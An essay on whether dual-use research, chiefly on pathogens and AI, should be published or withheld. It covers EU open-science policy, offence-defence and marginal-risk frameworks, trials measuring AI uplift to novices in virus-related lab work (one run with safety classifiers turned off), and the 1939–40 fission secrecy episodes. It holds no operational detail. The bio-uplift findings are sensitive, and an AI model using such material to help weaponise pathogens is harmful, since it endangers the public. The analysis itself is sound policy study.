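# Open and closed science for dual-use research: the rule "as open as possible, as closed as necessary" and its limits

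## What does "as open as possible, as closed as necessary" mean?

Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose, but someone could also use its results to cause serious harm. Most of the well-known cases come from biology. Suppose a team of virologists works out which mutations would let a bird flu virus attach to human cells. Laboratories that monitor farms could check their samples for these mutations, and vaccine makers could start work on the strains most likely to spread among people. Anyone who wanted to build such a strain could use the same findings. The team has to choose whether to publish all of them, some of them or none.

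The example closely resembles a real case. In 2024 a paper described the mutations that would switch the flu virus found in cattle from bird to human receptors. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from the Meselson Center at RAND, a research institute, lists it among the publications that have prompted debate about risky biology.

Funders, journals and AI laboratories each have to decide how open research should be. European research policy offers the rule "as open as possible, as closed as necessary", which began as guidance on datasets and which governments now apply to research much more widely. Openness is the default, and anyone who departs from it needs a reason. The rule does not define what reason is good enough when the withheld information could help to start an epidemic.

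### The terms

Much of science is dual-use in the loose sense, so policymakers single out a narrower class within the life sciences, dual-use research of concern (DURC). The US government's definition, which the RAND working paper reproduces, covers research that one can reasonably expect to yield knowledge, products or technologies that someone could misapply "with no, or only minor, modification" to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The condition about modification narrows the definition most. For example, a list of specific mutations is much closer to a weapon than a general study of how flu viruses enter cells.

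An information hazard is a risk from the spread of true information. The term is broader than DURC, since such a hazard can come from a desk study as easily as from a laboratory. The RAND group uses it partly because its own work includes subjects such as AI in biology. The truth of the information matters because peer review and replication make a result more reliable for an attacker as well as for a vaccine maker.

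Gain-of-function research means experiments that give an organism a new or stronger property. Much of it worries nobody, such as engineering bacteria to make insulin. The dispute concerns only experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful. In work made public in 2011, for example, American and Dutch scientists separately engineered mutant H5N1 bird flu viruses. In the case of the virologists, the information hazard is their list, which they may have obtained through a gain-of-function experiment, and their project would probably fall into the policy category of DURC.

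### Where the rule comes from

Horizon 2020 was the European Union's research funding programme for 2014 to 2020, with a budget of nearly €80 billion. Spichtinger and Siren write in *The Development of Research Data Management Policies in Horizon 2020* that the 2013 regulation behind the programme called for open access to research data, subject to limits for privacy, national security and intellectual property. In response, the European Commission set up a trial scheme, the Open Research Data Pilot, which covered selected fields at first and all fields from 2017.

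The phrase itself received its formal statement on 27 May 2016, in the Council of the European Union's *The transition towards an Open Science system* (2016). The ministers held that data from publicly funded projects "could be considered as a public good" and made reuse the starting point. They then named the grounds for restricting access: intellectual property, personal data and confidentiality, security concerns, economic competitiveness and "other legitimate interests". Two months later the phrase appeared in the European Commission's *Guidelines on FAIR Data Management in Horizon 2020* (2016), the handbook for grant holders. (FAIR stands for findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable.)

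Security was therefore on the list from the beginning, but projects seem to have rarely used it as a reason to opt out. Spichtinger and Siren report that 35% of projects in the pilot's core fields opted out between 2014 and 2016. The main reasons, in order, were intellectual property, privacy, and not expecting to produce any data.

The rule mostly required useful paperwork from grant holders. A project in the pilot had to submit a data management plan within six months of starting and update it when circumstances changed. The plan names the datasets the project will open and must explain why the project is withholding any other data. The European Commission wanted legal and contractual reasons kept separate from voluntary ones. The template also includes questions about whether the project needs a committee to approve requests for restricted data and how it will establish the identity of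 the person asking.

A project could also opt out of the pilot altogether when applying, while preparing the grant agreement or after signing it, and opting out did not affect its evaluation. UKRO's *Open Science Obligations in Horizon 2020* (2020), a factsheet from the office that advises British universities on EU funding, lists the accepted justifications, which include conflict with security obligations and any other legitimate reason. A project that opted out no longer had to give the Commission a plan for handling its data. Spichtinger and Siren objected that projects with strong reasons to protect their data most need such a plan, and they wanted one from every project.

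Horizon Europe, the successor programme, came close to that. The European Research Executive Agency, which manages many of the grants, explains in *Open science in Horizon Europe* that open science is now a legal obligation. Grant holders must keep a data management plan and justify in it any restriction on access. The list of grounds for closure has grown and now includes trade secrets, the Union's competitive interests and "security rules", alongside privacy, confidentiality, intellectual property and the grant holder's legitimate interests, such as selling a product.

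If the virologists held a Horizon Europe grant, they could keep their sequence data closed on security grounds and explain this in the plan. REA notes that researchers have no duty to publish, but any peer-reviewed article they choose to publish must be open access. The rule therefore allows degrees of openness for the data but not for a published article.

This is a problem because the dangerous part of a biology project may well be in the article. The RAND working paper gives the example of Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, who started an anthrax programme in 2001 after reading Western biomedical publications. According to the paper, he copied methods from articles in leading journals, and the group built a rudimentary laboratory and began growing the bacterium, but never carried out the planned attack. Closing datasets would not have hindered him, because he relied on published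 articles.

### From datasets to partnerships

Within a few years the phrase had spread well beyond data. In *Moving Past a Binary Framework* (2026), David Biggs, a former American diplomat at the Institute for Security and Development Policy in Stockholm, traces its spread into national security guidance and international agreements. He considers that spread a mistake.

The G7 (2021), a group of seven large industrial democracies, issued a Research Compact at Carbis Bay in England on 13 June 2021. It commits members to international collaboration that is "as open as possible and as secure as necessary". The small change from "closed" to "secure" matters because a partnership can hardly be closed in the way a file can. The members made a separate promise, in nearly the same words, about sharing research data, so they evidently saw collaboration and data sharing as different subjects.

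Canada followed a month later with its National Security Guidelines for Research Partnerships. (Biggs dates them to 2019 and places them before the Compact, but the government introduced them in July 2021.) The government applied the phrase to the "Canadian research ecosystem" as a whole. The guidelines use a risk assessment form with two sets of questions, headed "Know Your Research" and "Know Your Partner". The second set, about the company or institution partnering on the project, has no counterpart in the European data rules, where a data management plan covers what a project will share.

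The Government of Canada's *Progress Report on the Implementation of Canada's National Security Guidelines* gives figures for the guidelines' first year in a grants programme for research with private-sector partners. Officials sent 48 of the 1,158 applications (about 4%) to the national security agencies for advice. The government refused 32 of the 48 because it judged that the risk could not be reduced enough.

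The EU took the same step in the Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation of 23 May 2024 on enhancing research security* (2024). It addresses the unwanted transfer of knowledge, foreign interference, and breaches of ethics or integrity. The Recommendation sets out nine principles for "responsible internationalisation", but the ACA, an association for academic cooperation, points out that it contains no binding provisions. The phrase "as open as possible, as closed as necessary" appears in a passage where one sentence both encourages international cooperation and asks for research outputs to be findable and reusable. Biggs reasonably complains that a reader cannot tell whether the rule now applies to the outputs or the cooperation.

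Baccigotti, a specialist in knowledge transfer, says the meaning of "closed" has widened as a result. It used to refer to patents, commercial use, personal data, confidentiality and ethics; it now also covers the leakage of dual-use technology, foreign interference and the misuse of results. National security was already in the 2013 regulation, so this is better seen as a change of emphasis than of principle. Scientific bodies have reacted with some unease. The International Science Council, in a 2025 statement that Biggs quotes, called the phrase an "increasingly used policy mantra" and warned against extending it "beyond legitimate need". ALLEA, the federation of European academies, took a milder line in *Research Collaboration and Research Security in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape*, treating openness as a guiding principle rather than an end in itself and accepting that research policy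 must take account of security.

### Is it the wrong rule for partnerships?

Biggs does not object to applying the rule to data. A file is either shared with someone or it isn't. Seemingly subtler arrangements, such as tiered access or anonymised datasets, consist of a series of such decisions. An analyst who turns confidential records into a public summary creates new data, while the originals stay restricted.

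Biggs argues that a partnership is nothing like this. Calling one "more open" or "more closed" implies a trade-off between openness and security. Scientists, whose careers depend on publication and exchange, hear a demand to collaborate less, while security officials, who are cautious by profession, see any remaining openness as a gap they have yet to close. Officials can then use the wording to justify restrictions that damage research without making it safer. Biggs would keep the phrase for data only and replace it elsewhere with a sentence from the G7 (2022) principles on research security, which describes openness and security as "complementary and mutually reinforcing".

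The account of how each side hears the phrase is plausible, but the evidence that the phrase itself causes the damage is weaker. Biggs cites abandoned partnerships between British and Chinese institutions, delays in vetting foreign scientists, and compliance costs that fall hardest on small universities, and he admits that the overall effect is hard to quantify. But these problems result from checks and paperwork, and it is hard to believe that better wording would have prevented them. Canada's figures are mild evidence against the claim. Under a policy that used the phrase, 59% of the applications received funding, which the Government of Canada says is consistent with the rate before the guidelines. That figure covers one programme in one year and leaves out researchers who never applied.

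His alternative wording does fit cases where the danger is that a partner will steal or divert the work. A university can reduce that danger by checking who its partners are, who pays them and what obligations they are under, and can then share more with them.

The danger with the virologists' list is that a reader could misuse it. Checking recipients helps up to a point, because it lets the team send the list to a vaccine maker it trusts. Among people who have passed those checks, more security does allow more openness. But publication also gives the list to people who haven't been checked, and the team can keep it from those with bad intentions only by keeping it from many with good ones. This is a trade-off between openness and security, even if the two goals are called complementary.

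The G7 members seem to recognise this. The document containing the sentence Biggs prefers also accepts that controlling access to research is sometimes justified. It calls on governments to maintain openness "to the maximum extent" while providing safeguards for research with adverse ethical or security implications, which is a longer version of the old rule. Canada's ministers used both the complementary phrase and "as secure as necessary" in one paragraph, and the second was presumably the one applied to the 32 refused applicants. NSERC, the Canadian funder that ran the programme, has joined the other federal research funders in applying the phrase to methods, data and results as well as to partners.

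Biggs is writing about foreign interference and never claims to have solved the problem of dangerous results. Under his division, such results fall on the data side, where he would leave the rule unchanged. His reform might well improve relations between universities and security services, but it would not help the virologists.

### What the rule leaves open

Under Horizon Europe, the grant holder makes the initial decision about what to close and records the reason. In Horizon 2020, a single consortium member could keep its own data closed if the partners' agreement allowed it. These arrangements are sensible for a patent, where the grant holder knows the business best, but less so for a pathogen, because the scientists have careers to build on the result and usually no training in how someone might misuse it. The G7 principles say that researchers cannot be expected to become security experts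 without outside support. The RAND working paper would add the organisation's leadership and an independent review body to the decision.

The rule also provides no test for deciding what to close. A company's wish to file a patent and a threat to public safety both count as "legitimate interests", with no ranking between them and no mention of how likely or large the harm might be, or whether an attacker could find the information elsewhere. A team must justify what it closes but not what it opens. The Horizon 2020 template asks about ethical or legal issues that might affect sharing, but a team that hasn't noticed a hazard can't report it.

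Timing is another gap. A plan due in the sixth month may come too late if the danger was visible in the proposal, or too early if the danger emerges only from the results. Projects must update the plan when there are significant changes, but they have to recognise those changes themselves. Under the procedure in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, researchers complete one assessment before they submit a proposal and another within eight weeks of starting, then repeat both at the end.

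The rule's most serious omission is that it doesn't tell a team which mistake to risk when the team can't tell whether a result is dangerous. It only sets a default, which is to open the data. The Horizon 2020 rules let a project change its decision at any stage, but only a decision to withhold can be fully reversed. A team can release withheld data a year later, but deleting published data from a repository doesn't remove the copies other people have made. Withholding a harmless result delays the work that depends on it, and people may die if that work is a vaccine. Releasing a dangerous result exposes the public to the worst misuse any reader is capable of, for as long as the information remains useful.

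## When does publishing dangerous knowledge do more harm than good?

The European rule makes openness the default and leaves the virologists to decide whether their list of mutations deserves an exception. To decide, they need a rough idea of how much the list would help an attacker and how much it would help everyone else. They can't measure either directly, but they can break the question into smaller ones they know something about.

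### The case on each side

The simplest reason to publish is that scientists make mistakes. Other laboratories can check a result only if they can see it, and an error in the list would have farm laboratories looking for the wrong viruses. Openness also speeds up work on countermeasures, whether the threat is natural or deliberate. *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), the National Academies' summary of an April 2025 workshop on computational biology, reports that many participants made both points, though the Academies did not endorse them. Most of the benefits of open science are unrelated to security. For example, it contributes to economic growth and lets the public see what it is paying for.

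Secrecy also gives power to whoever keeps the secret. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) warns that restriction could leave a few wealthy research groups and nations in control of the field's advances. A laboratory could also cite the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep a profitable result to itself.

The main argument against publishing dangerous research is that nobody can take a published result back from people who would misuse it. A result that is harmless alone can also be dangerous when combined with already published work, and several workshop participants thought reviewers should take this into account.

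Few people completely reject the case for publishing or the case for withholding. Whittlestone and Ovadya suspect that most of the disagreement comes from different beliefs about how bad the risks of each are, whether withholding a result stops anyone, and how dangerous future technology will be. If so, the disagreement is largely about facts that vary from one result to the next.

### What an attacker gains

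*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) is the most systematic attempt to list the relevant facts. In international relations, the offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. The paper applies this concept to a piece of knowledge, where the balance depends on whether disclosure would increase or reduce the harm from deliberate misuse.

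On the attacker's side, Shevlane and Dafoe start with counterfactual possession, meaning that the attacker would have obtained the knowledge without the publication. Attackers might work it out themselves or get it from each other. A state weapons programme with good virologists could perhaps produce the list of mutations unaided, in which case publishing it gives the programme little. But they warn against considering only the most capable attackers, since usually many more could use a result than could have discovered it.

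Attackers might also get the knowledge from another research team that publishes it first, and scientists often give this as a reason to publish. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude it from the decision, because every team in the field can say the same about the others. They would instead have each team ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

The harm also depends on whether attackers could use what they read. They have to find the research, understand it, and have whatever else the attack requires. Some publications contain nearly everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without years of training and an expensive laboratory. Defensive research can help attackers too, since a description of how a detection system works also shows how to evade it.

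Publication makes the most difference to people of middling ability, who can apply a result but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, the zone extends up to nearly their level. If the publication includes a tool that works at the press of a button, the zone extends down to people with hardly any skill. A single AI paper can widen the zone in both directions, because its central insight helps strong teams and its code helps weak ones.

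### What a defender gains

Defenders may also have the knowledge already. For instance, large technology companies employ many of the people most likely to discover a new way of abusing their platforms. Publication can still help by drawing attention to the danger, but only if the danger wasn't already obvious.

If the knowledge is new to the defenders, its value depends on how many people will work on a solution and whether one exists. A superficial flaw is easier to fix than one that is fundamental to the system. Detecting an attack is sometimes enough, but it hardly helps if the attack is too powerful.

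Finally, the solution has to reach the people who need it. A website's owner can protect every visitor by fixing the code once, but a flaw in a common door lock remains in each building until the owner pays for a new lock.

The virologists' list does well on some of these points and badly on others. Laboratories that already sequence farm samples could start looking for the mutations almost immediately. A vaccine would take much longer, because someone has to develop it, manufacture it and persuade people to take it. The list is useful mainly to a fairly small number of laboratories and companies, so sharing it privately is more practical.

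### A worked example

Let p be the chance of a serious attack and d the share of the harm that defences would prevent. The remaining risk is p × (1 − d). Publishing makes people safer than secrecy does when p₁(1 − d₁) is less than p₀(1 − d₀), where the subscript 1 stands for publication and 0 for secrecy.

| Invented case | Chance of attack (p) | Harm prevented (d) | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
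| Software flaw, secret | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Software flaw, published | 30% | 90% | 3% |
| Pathogen finding, secret | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Pathogen finding, published | 0.3% | 20% | 0.24% |

Publication triples the chance of an attack in both cases. It still cuts the risk from the software flaw by more than two-thirds, because 90% of users install the patch, but it more than doubles the risk from the pathogen. When publication triples the chance of attack and no defence existed before, new defences must prevent at least two-thirds of the harm to leave the public no worse off.

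The formula leaves out how bad the attack would be. The pathogen risk rises by only 0.14 percentage points, which is small compared with the software figures, but if a pandemic would kill a million people, that increase amounts to 1,400 expected deaths.

The formula also omits every benefit of publishing except protection from attackers. This omission is serious for the virologists, whose list is meant chiefly as a defence against natural outbreaks. If publishing the list also reduced the chance of an equally deadly natural pandemic over the same period from 1% to 0.8%, that reduction of 0.2 percentage points would outweigh the added risk of attack, and publication would save lives overall. Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge this limit and describe their framework as one input to a decision about publishing. The harder problem is that nobody knows the real values of p and d for a pathogen, and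 small changes in them can reverse the answer.

### Why software is a poor guide

People who discover a software flaw usually tell the maker first and publish after the maker has had time to fix it. Security researchers defend this practice by arguing that attackers will find the flaw anyway, that defenders can't prepare for what they don't know about, and that secrecy is a weak form of protection.

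Shevlane and Dafoe noticed AI researchers using the same arguments in 2019, after OpenAI delayed the release of its text-generating model GPT-2. For example, a University of Washington team that had built a model called Grover to write fake news used these arguments to justify publishing the code.

The arguments for publishing are good in the case of software. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. New flaws also turn up constantly, and finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery, so attackers may well find the same flaws themselves.

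In other fields some or all of this is false. There is still no vaccine for HIV, so a paper on how to make a similar virus would help defenders much less. Flu is an intermediate case, since flu vaccines exist but take time to produce. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He admitted that the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear research is the extreme case, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

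Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI often resembles these fields more than it resembles software, because its misuse tends to exploit ordinary social habits. In their example, criminals used generated speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Software that detects AI-generated material offers limited help. When the Grover team filtered their model's articles through their own detector, the articles that got past it were harder to catch.

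They tentatively conclude that publishing does more harm than good to security in a "significant fraction" of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They argue from examples and don't try to measure the fraction. I think the much stronger point is that researchers can't establish the right policy for AI or virology by quoting the norms of software security.

### The reply from defenders of openness

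The best-known reply concerns open weights, the practice of publishing a trained AI model's parameters so that anyone can run and modify it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) agree that developers can't reverse such a release or monitor what people do afterwards. They also credit it with several benefits: outside researchers can study the model and repeat each other's experiments, companies can use it without sending private data to the developer, and no single firm decides what counts as acceptable behaviour.

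Some researchers object that people who warn about open models rarely specify how much risk the models add. They define this marginal risk as the extra risk compared with closed models or with existing tools such as search engines. A study showing that an open model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens is little evidence of marginal risk if the same information is on Wikipedia.

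To measure marginal risk, an analyst would have to:

- name the threat and the people behind it
- describe the risk that exists without open models
- describe the existing defences
- show what open models add
- consider how easily new defences could respond
- state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and judged six incomplete. They stress that an incomplete study may still be right.

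The method doesn't always favour openness. The researchers who proposed it tested it and rated the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Open models had made such images much easier to produce and were already on too many computers to be recalled.

These ratings date from early 2024, and the first depended on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that the share of apprentice-level cyber tasks leading models could complete had risen from just over 10% in early 2024 to about half. It also put open models only four to eight months behind closed ones. Defenders have the better models too, so the first rating may still be correct, but someone would need to reassess it.

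The two approaches also conflict over the argument that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature. Shevlane and Dafoe would ignore it, whereas Kapoor and colleagues treat how much a paper adds as the central question. Each view seems partly right. Published information can't be withdrawn, and withholding a copy of it protects no one. But a long series of papers that each add very little can together provide a complete method, and a team that considers only its own contribution will never see a reason to stop. Kapoor and colleagues accept that their framework can't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the risks against the benefits and can't cover risks that no one has thought of.

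### Is skill the real barrier?

Another argument for openness is that a lack of information never held attackers back. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and find hard to write down, such as how to keep a culture sterile or tell by eye whether cells are healthy. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that skill is often the main barrier for untrained people. If so, most of those who might misuse the virologists' list would lack the skill to use it.

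AI offers a way to test the argument, because a chatbot can explain published methods to a beginner and answer questions during the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. They attempted the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless one. The staff told them what to produce but not how. One group had the internet without AI, and the other had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

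The core sequence consisted of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). AI gave no visible advantage, but nine successes are too few for a firm conclusion. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

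Other measurements favoured AI slightly. In the cell-culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded and 55% of the others did, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis designed after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's summary for general readers, claims "some confidence that there was not a large effect". That is fair if "large" means a tripling, which is above the top of the estimated range.

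The results for the internet-only group matter more for decisions about publishing, because they show what beginners can do with material that is already public. About one in fifteen completed the core sequence. Participants had free use of a laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the steps into one project, so a real attacker would find it harder. But more than half of the group taught themselves to culture cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that video can teach some of this tacit knowledge.

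The models in the trial date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case. Studies of written and computer-based tasks already show larger effects. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Scale Labs, working with the biosecurity group SecureBio, reports that novices with AI beat trained experts on several computer-based tests. Carrying out a protocol is harder than writing one, and in Hong's trial the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. But Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that novices have also succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in the institute's internal studies.

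The skill barrier therefore seems real for beginners, though lower than its defenders suggest. It offers the least protection against trained biologists, who are best placed to misuse a list of mutations because they already have the skills and lack only the list. Hong and colleagues did not test this group. The barrier will also fall as beginners get better tools, and a paper published today will still be available then, so the virologists have to consider what both present and future readers could do with it.

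### One publisher is enough

In practice, the virologists may not be the only ones deciding whether to publish, because several laboratories may reach the same result at about the same time and any of them can make it public.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists who accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think that publishing would be too dangerous. One disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. Everyone involved wants the best for humanity, but the outcome depends entirely on the person with the most favourable view of publishing. With more people, that view is more likely to be badly wrong, a problem the paper calls the unilateralist's curse.

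If each of N independent groups has a probability p of wrongly deciding to publish, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. (This p is different from the chance of attack in the earlier example.) With 20 groups and a 5% chance for each, the probability is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, so the result will probably be published even though each group is almost certain to withhold it.

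The same arithmetic shows why "someone else will publish it" is true but a bad basis for policy. If one of the 20 groups decides never to publish, the risk falls only from 64% to 62%, so its restraint seems to make little difference. If all 20 become more careful and each reduces its chance of publishing by mistake to 1%, the risk falls to about 18%. This calculation assumes that the groups make mistakes independently. Scientists who read the same journals and attend the same conferences probably don't, and the more their errors coincide, the closer the overall risk gets to the original 5% for a single group.

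Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. Groups could apply it by discussing a dangerous result with each other, but that may mean disclosing it. A group could instead ask whether most of the others would vote to publish, or assume that it is the most optimistic of them and require a stronger case for publishing. Bostrom and colleagues also describe rules that let one person decide. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest member decide, would remove the bias, though they don't recommend that one.

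The unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any one member of a group can block an action. If five reviewers must all approve a harmless paper and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting, they will block it about 23% of the time. Adding reviewers therefore does not always improve decisions, and a majority vote avoids both problems better than a system of vetoes.

Bostrom and colleagues raise the main objection themselves, which is that much historical progress came from people who defied the majority. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War if he had first imagined a vote among his colleagues. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past scholars may have been so deferential that some recklessness did them good. They doubt that modern scientists, who win prizes for being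 first, are too deferential.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics behind the curse but thinks society often copes with it. For example, a chemist who is too optimistic about a new drug does little damage because later trials are meant to catch the mistake. He thinks the curse matters most for new technologies, poorly regulated fields and small risks of enormous harm. He cites gain-of-function research on flu, where the usual scientific checks were not designed for the danger.

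There is some evidence that people behave this way. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers and members of the public. People usually acted alone too often, because they went ahead when their own information only slightly favoured it and gave too little weight to what others might know. Fear of sole blame for a bad outcome reduced this excess when only a few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high. Those conditions may describe a handful of specialist flu laboratories better than they describe everyone who can post a dataset online.

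## What happened when scientists tried to withhold results?

In the spring of 1939, only a few laboratories could test whether uranium would sustain a chain reaction, and their physicists knew that the answer might lead to a bomb. Some of them tried to persuade the rest to stop publishing. The attempt failed within weeks, after one group refused, but a second one largely succeeded in the United States a year later. Cryptographers, virologists and synthetic biologists have since faced similar choices.

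### Nuclear fission, 1939–40

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began worrying about chain reactions in 1933. He realised that if a neutron striking a nucleus released two more, each could strike another nucleus, and the reaction might grow into an explosion. *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's 1976 history based on interviews and the physicists' letters, describes how Szilard persuaded the British government to keep his patent on the idea secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. He predicted that many people would think this premature "until it will be too late to take any action". Leading British physicists thought his reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted to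 make money from the patent.

News of uranium fission reached New York in January 1939. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret, and Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Fermi considered a chain reaction unlikely and thought the cautious course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume a chain reaction would happen and take precautions.

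On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie), whose team in Paris was working on the same question. Judging by Weart's summary, he wrote that it might be necessary to prevent publication, that nobody had reached a conclusion, and that he would send a cable if they did. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard remembered a firmer message, that there should be no publication if fission turned out to release neutrons. On 4 February Fermi wrote to Joliot and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the Paris team published its finding that fission does release neutrons.

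The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. On 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, they sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, urged Fermi to withhold them. He disagreed but accepted the majority view, and the journal delayed publication. When the Paris paper appeared, Fermi argued that there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that the crucial figure, the number of neutrons released per fission, was still unpublished.

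Szilard and his friends then proposed a formal arrangement. Authors would send papers to journals to establish who made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and Niels Bohr agreed, though he doubted that anyone could keep the important results from military experts.

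In early April, Joliot called the proposal "very reasonable" but too late, because an American news service had already reported that a Washington laboratory had seen neutrons from uranium. Szilard answered that those neutrons were a harmless side effect and that the Washington group had promised to cooperate, but Joliot cabled back that he would publish.

Joliot had better reasons for publishing than the news report. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he needed to publish first to attract money for nuclear power, which seemed much closer than a bomb. His team doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees with little standing at Columbia. They also expected the manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account from 1945,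 Smyth instead says Joliot was reacting to a letter an American group had already sent to the *Physical Review*. Smyth also lists Fermi among the physicists behind the push for secrecy, which makes the effort look more united than it was.

On 22 April *Nature* published the Paris team's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and Weart credits the paper with setting off official research in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union. The paper's effect is hard to judge because the general idea was already in the newspapers. According to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of reactions to the discovery, it was "common knowledge" in 1939 that a bomb had come closer.

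### The American embargo and the silence in the journals

The second attempt began with individual papers. In February 1940 Szilard finished calculations showing that a nuclear reactor would probably work, and asked the *Physical Review* not to print them. Fermi had meanwhile been measuring how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, which would determine whether it could serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons. He lost his temper when Szilard suggested withholding the measurement, but George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, eventually asked him to keep it secret.

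Szilard wanted the government to take charge. In April an admiral suggested that the physicists could censor themselves if they felt it necessary. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin organised this through the National Research Council. Journal editors sent him papers that might be sensitive, and his committee circulated them by post, cleared the harmless ones and held back the rest. Breit told editors he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so the authors would get credit. Smyth describes the scheme as "purely voluntary" and very successful.

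It came too late to stop a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, which the *Physical Review* printed on 15 June. The letter described the first step towards making plutonium. McMillan and Abelson hadn't connected their work on new elements with fission, so they saw no reason to withhold it. Only weeks earlier, Szilard had persuaded Louis Turner at Princeton to delay a paper predicting the whole route to plutonium.

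The best evidence that withholding mattered concerns Fermi's carbon figure. German scientists made their own measurement, got it wrong, and gave up on carbon in favor of heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war. But David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, offers other explanations for the German failure (*David Holloway's Interview*, Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018). He says that German research was fragmented and that Werner Heisenberg, its best-known physicist, was unclear about how much material a bomb would need.

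Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics and correctly concluded that there was a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. The embargo was only part of the reason the papers had stopped. As Smyth explains, most American physicists were doing war work by then, and Breit's committee had hardly any papers left to review.

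Flyorov's letter probably had less influence than spying did. A reviewer of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books (1995) doubts that the letter would have been enough by itself. A Soviet agent had already passed on a British report that a bomb was feasible, which reached Moscow in October 1941. Stalin approved a small project in September 1942 and made it a crash programme only after Hiroshima. Published work also helped. Two Soviet physicists built on a paper by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Birmingham, to calculate how much uranium a bomb would need. Peierls had wondered whether to publish the paper.

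An alert reader could therefore infer from the silence that a project existed, but not how to build a bomb. Breit's committee could perhaps have hidden even the project's existence by letting through more of the harmless papers, if American physicists had still been writing them.

### Cryptography and Directive 189

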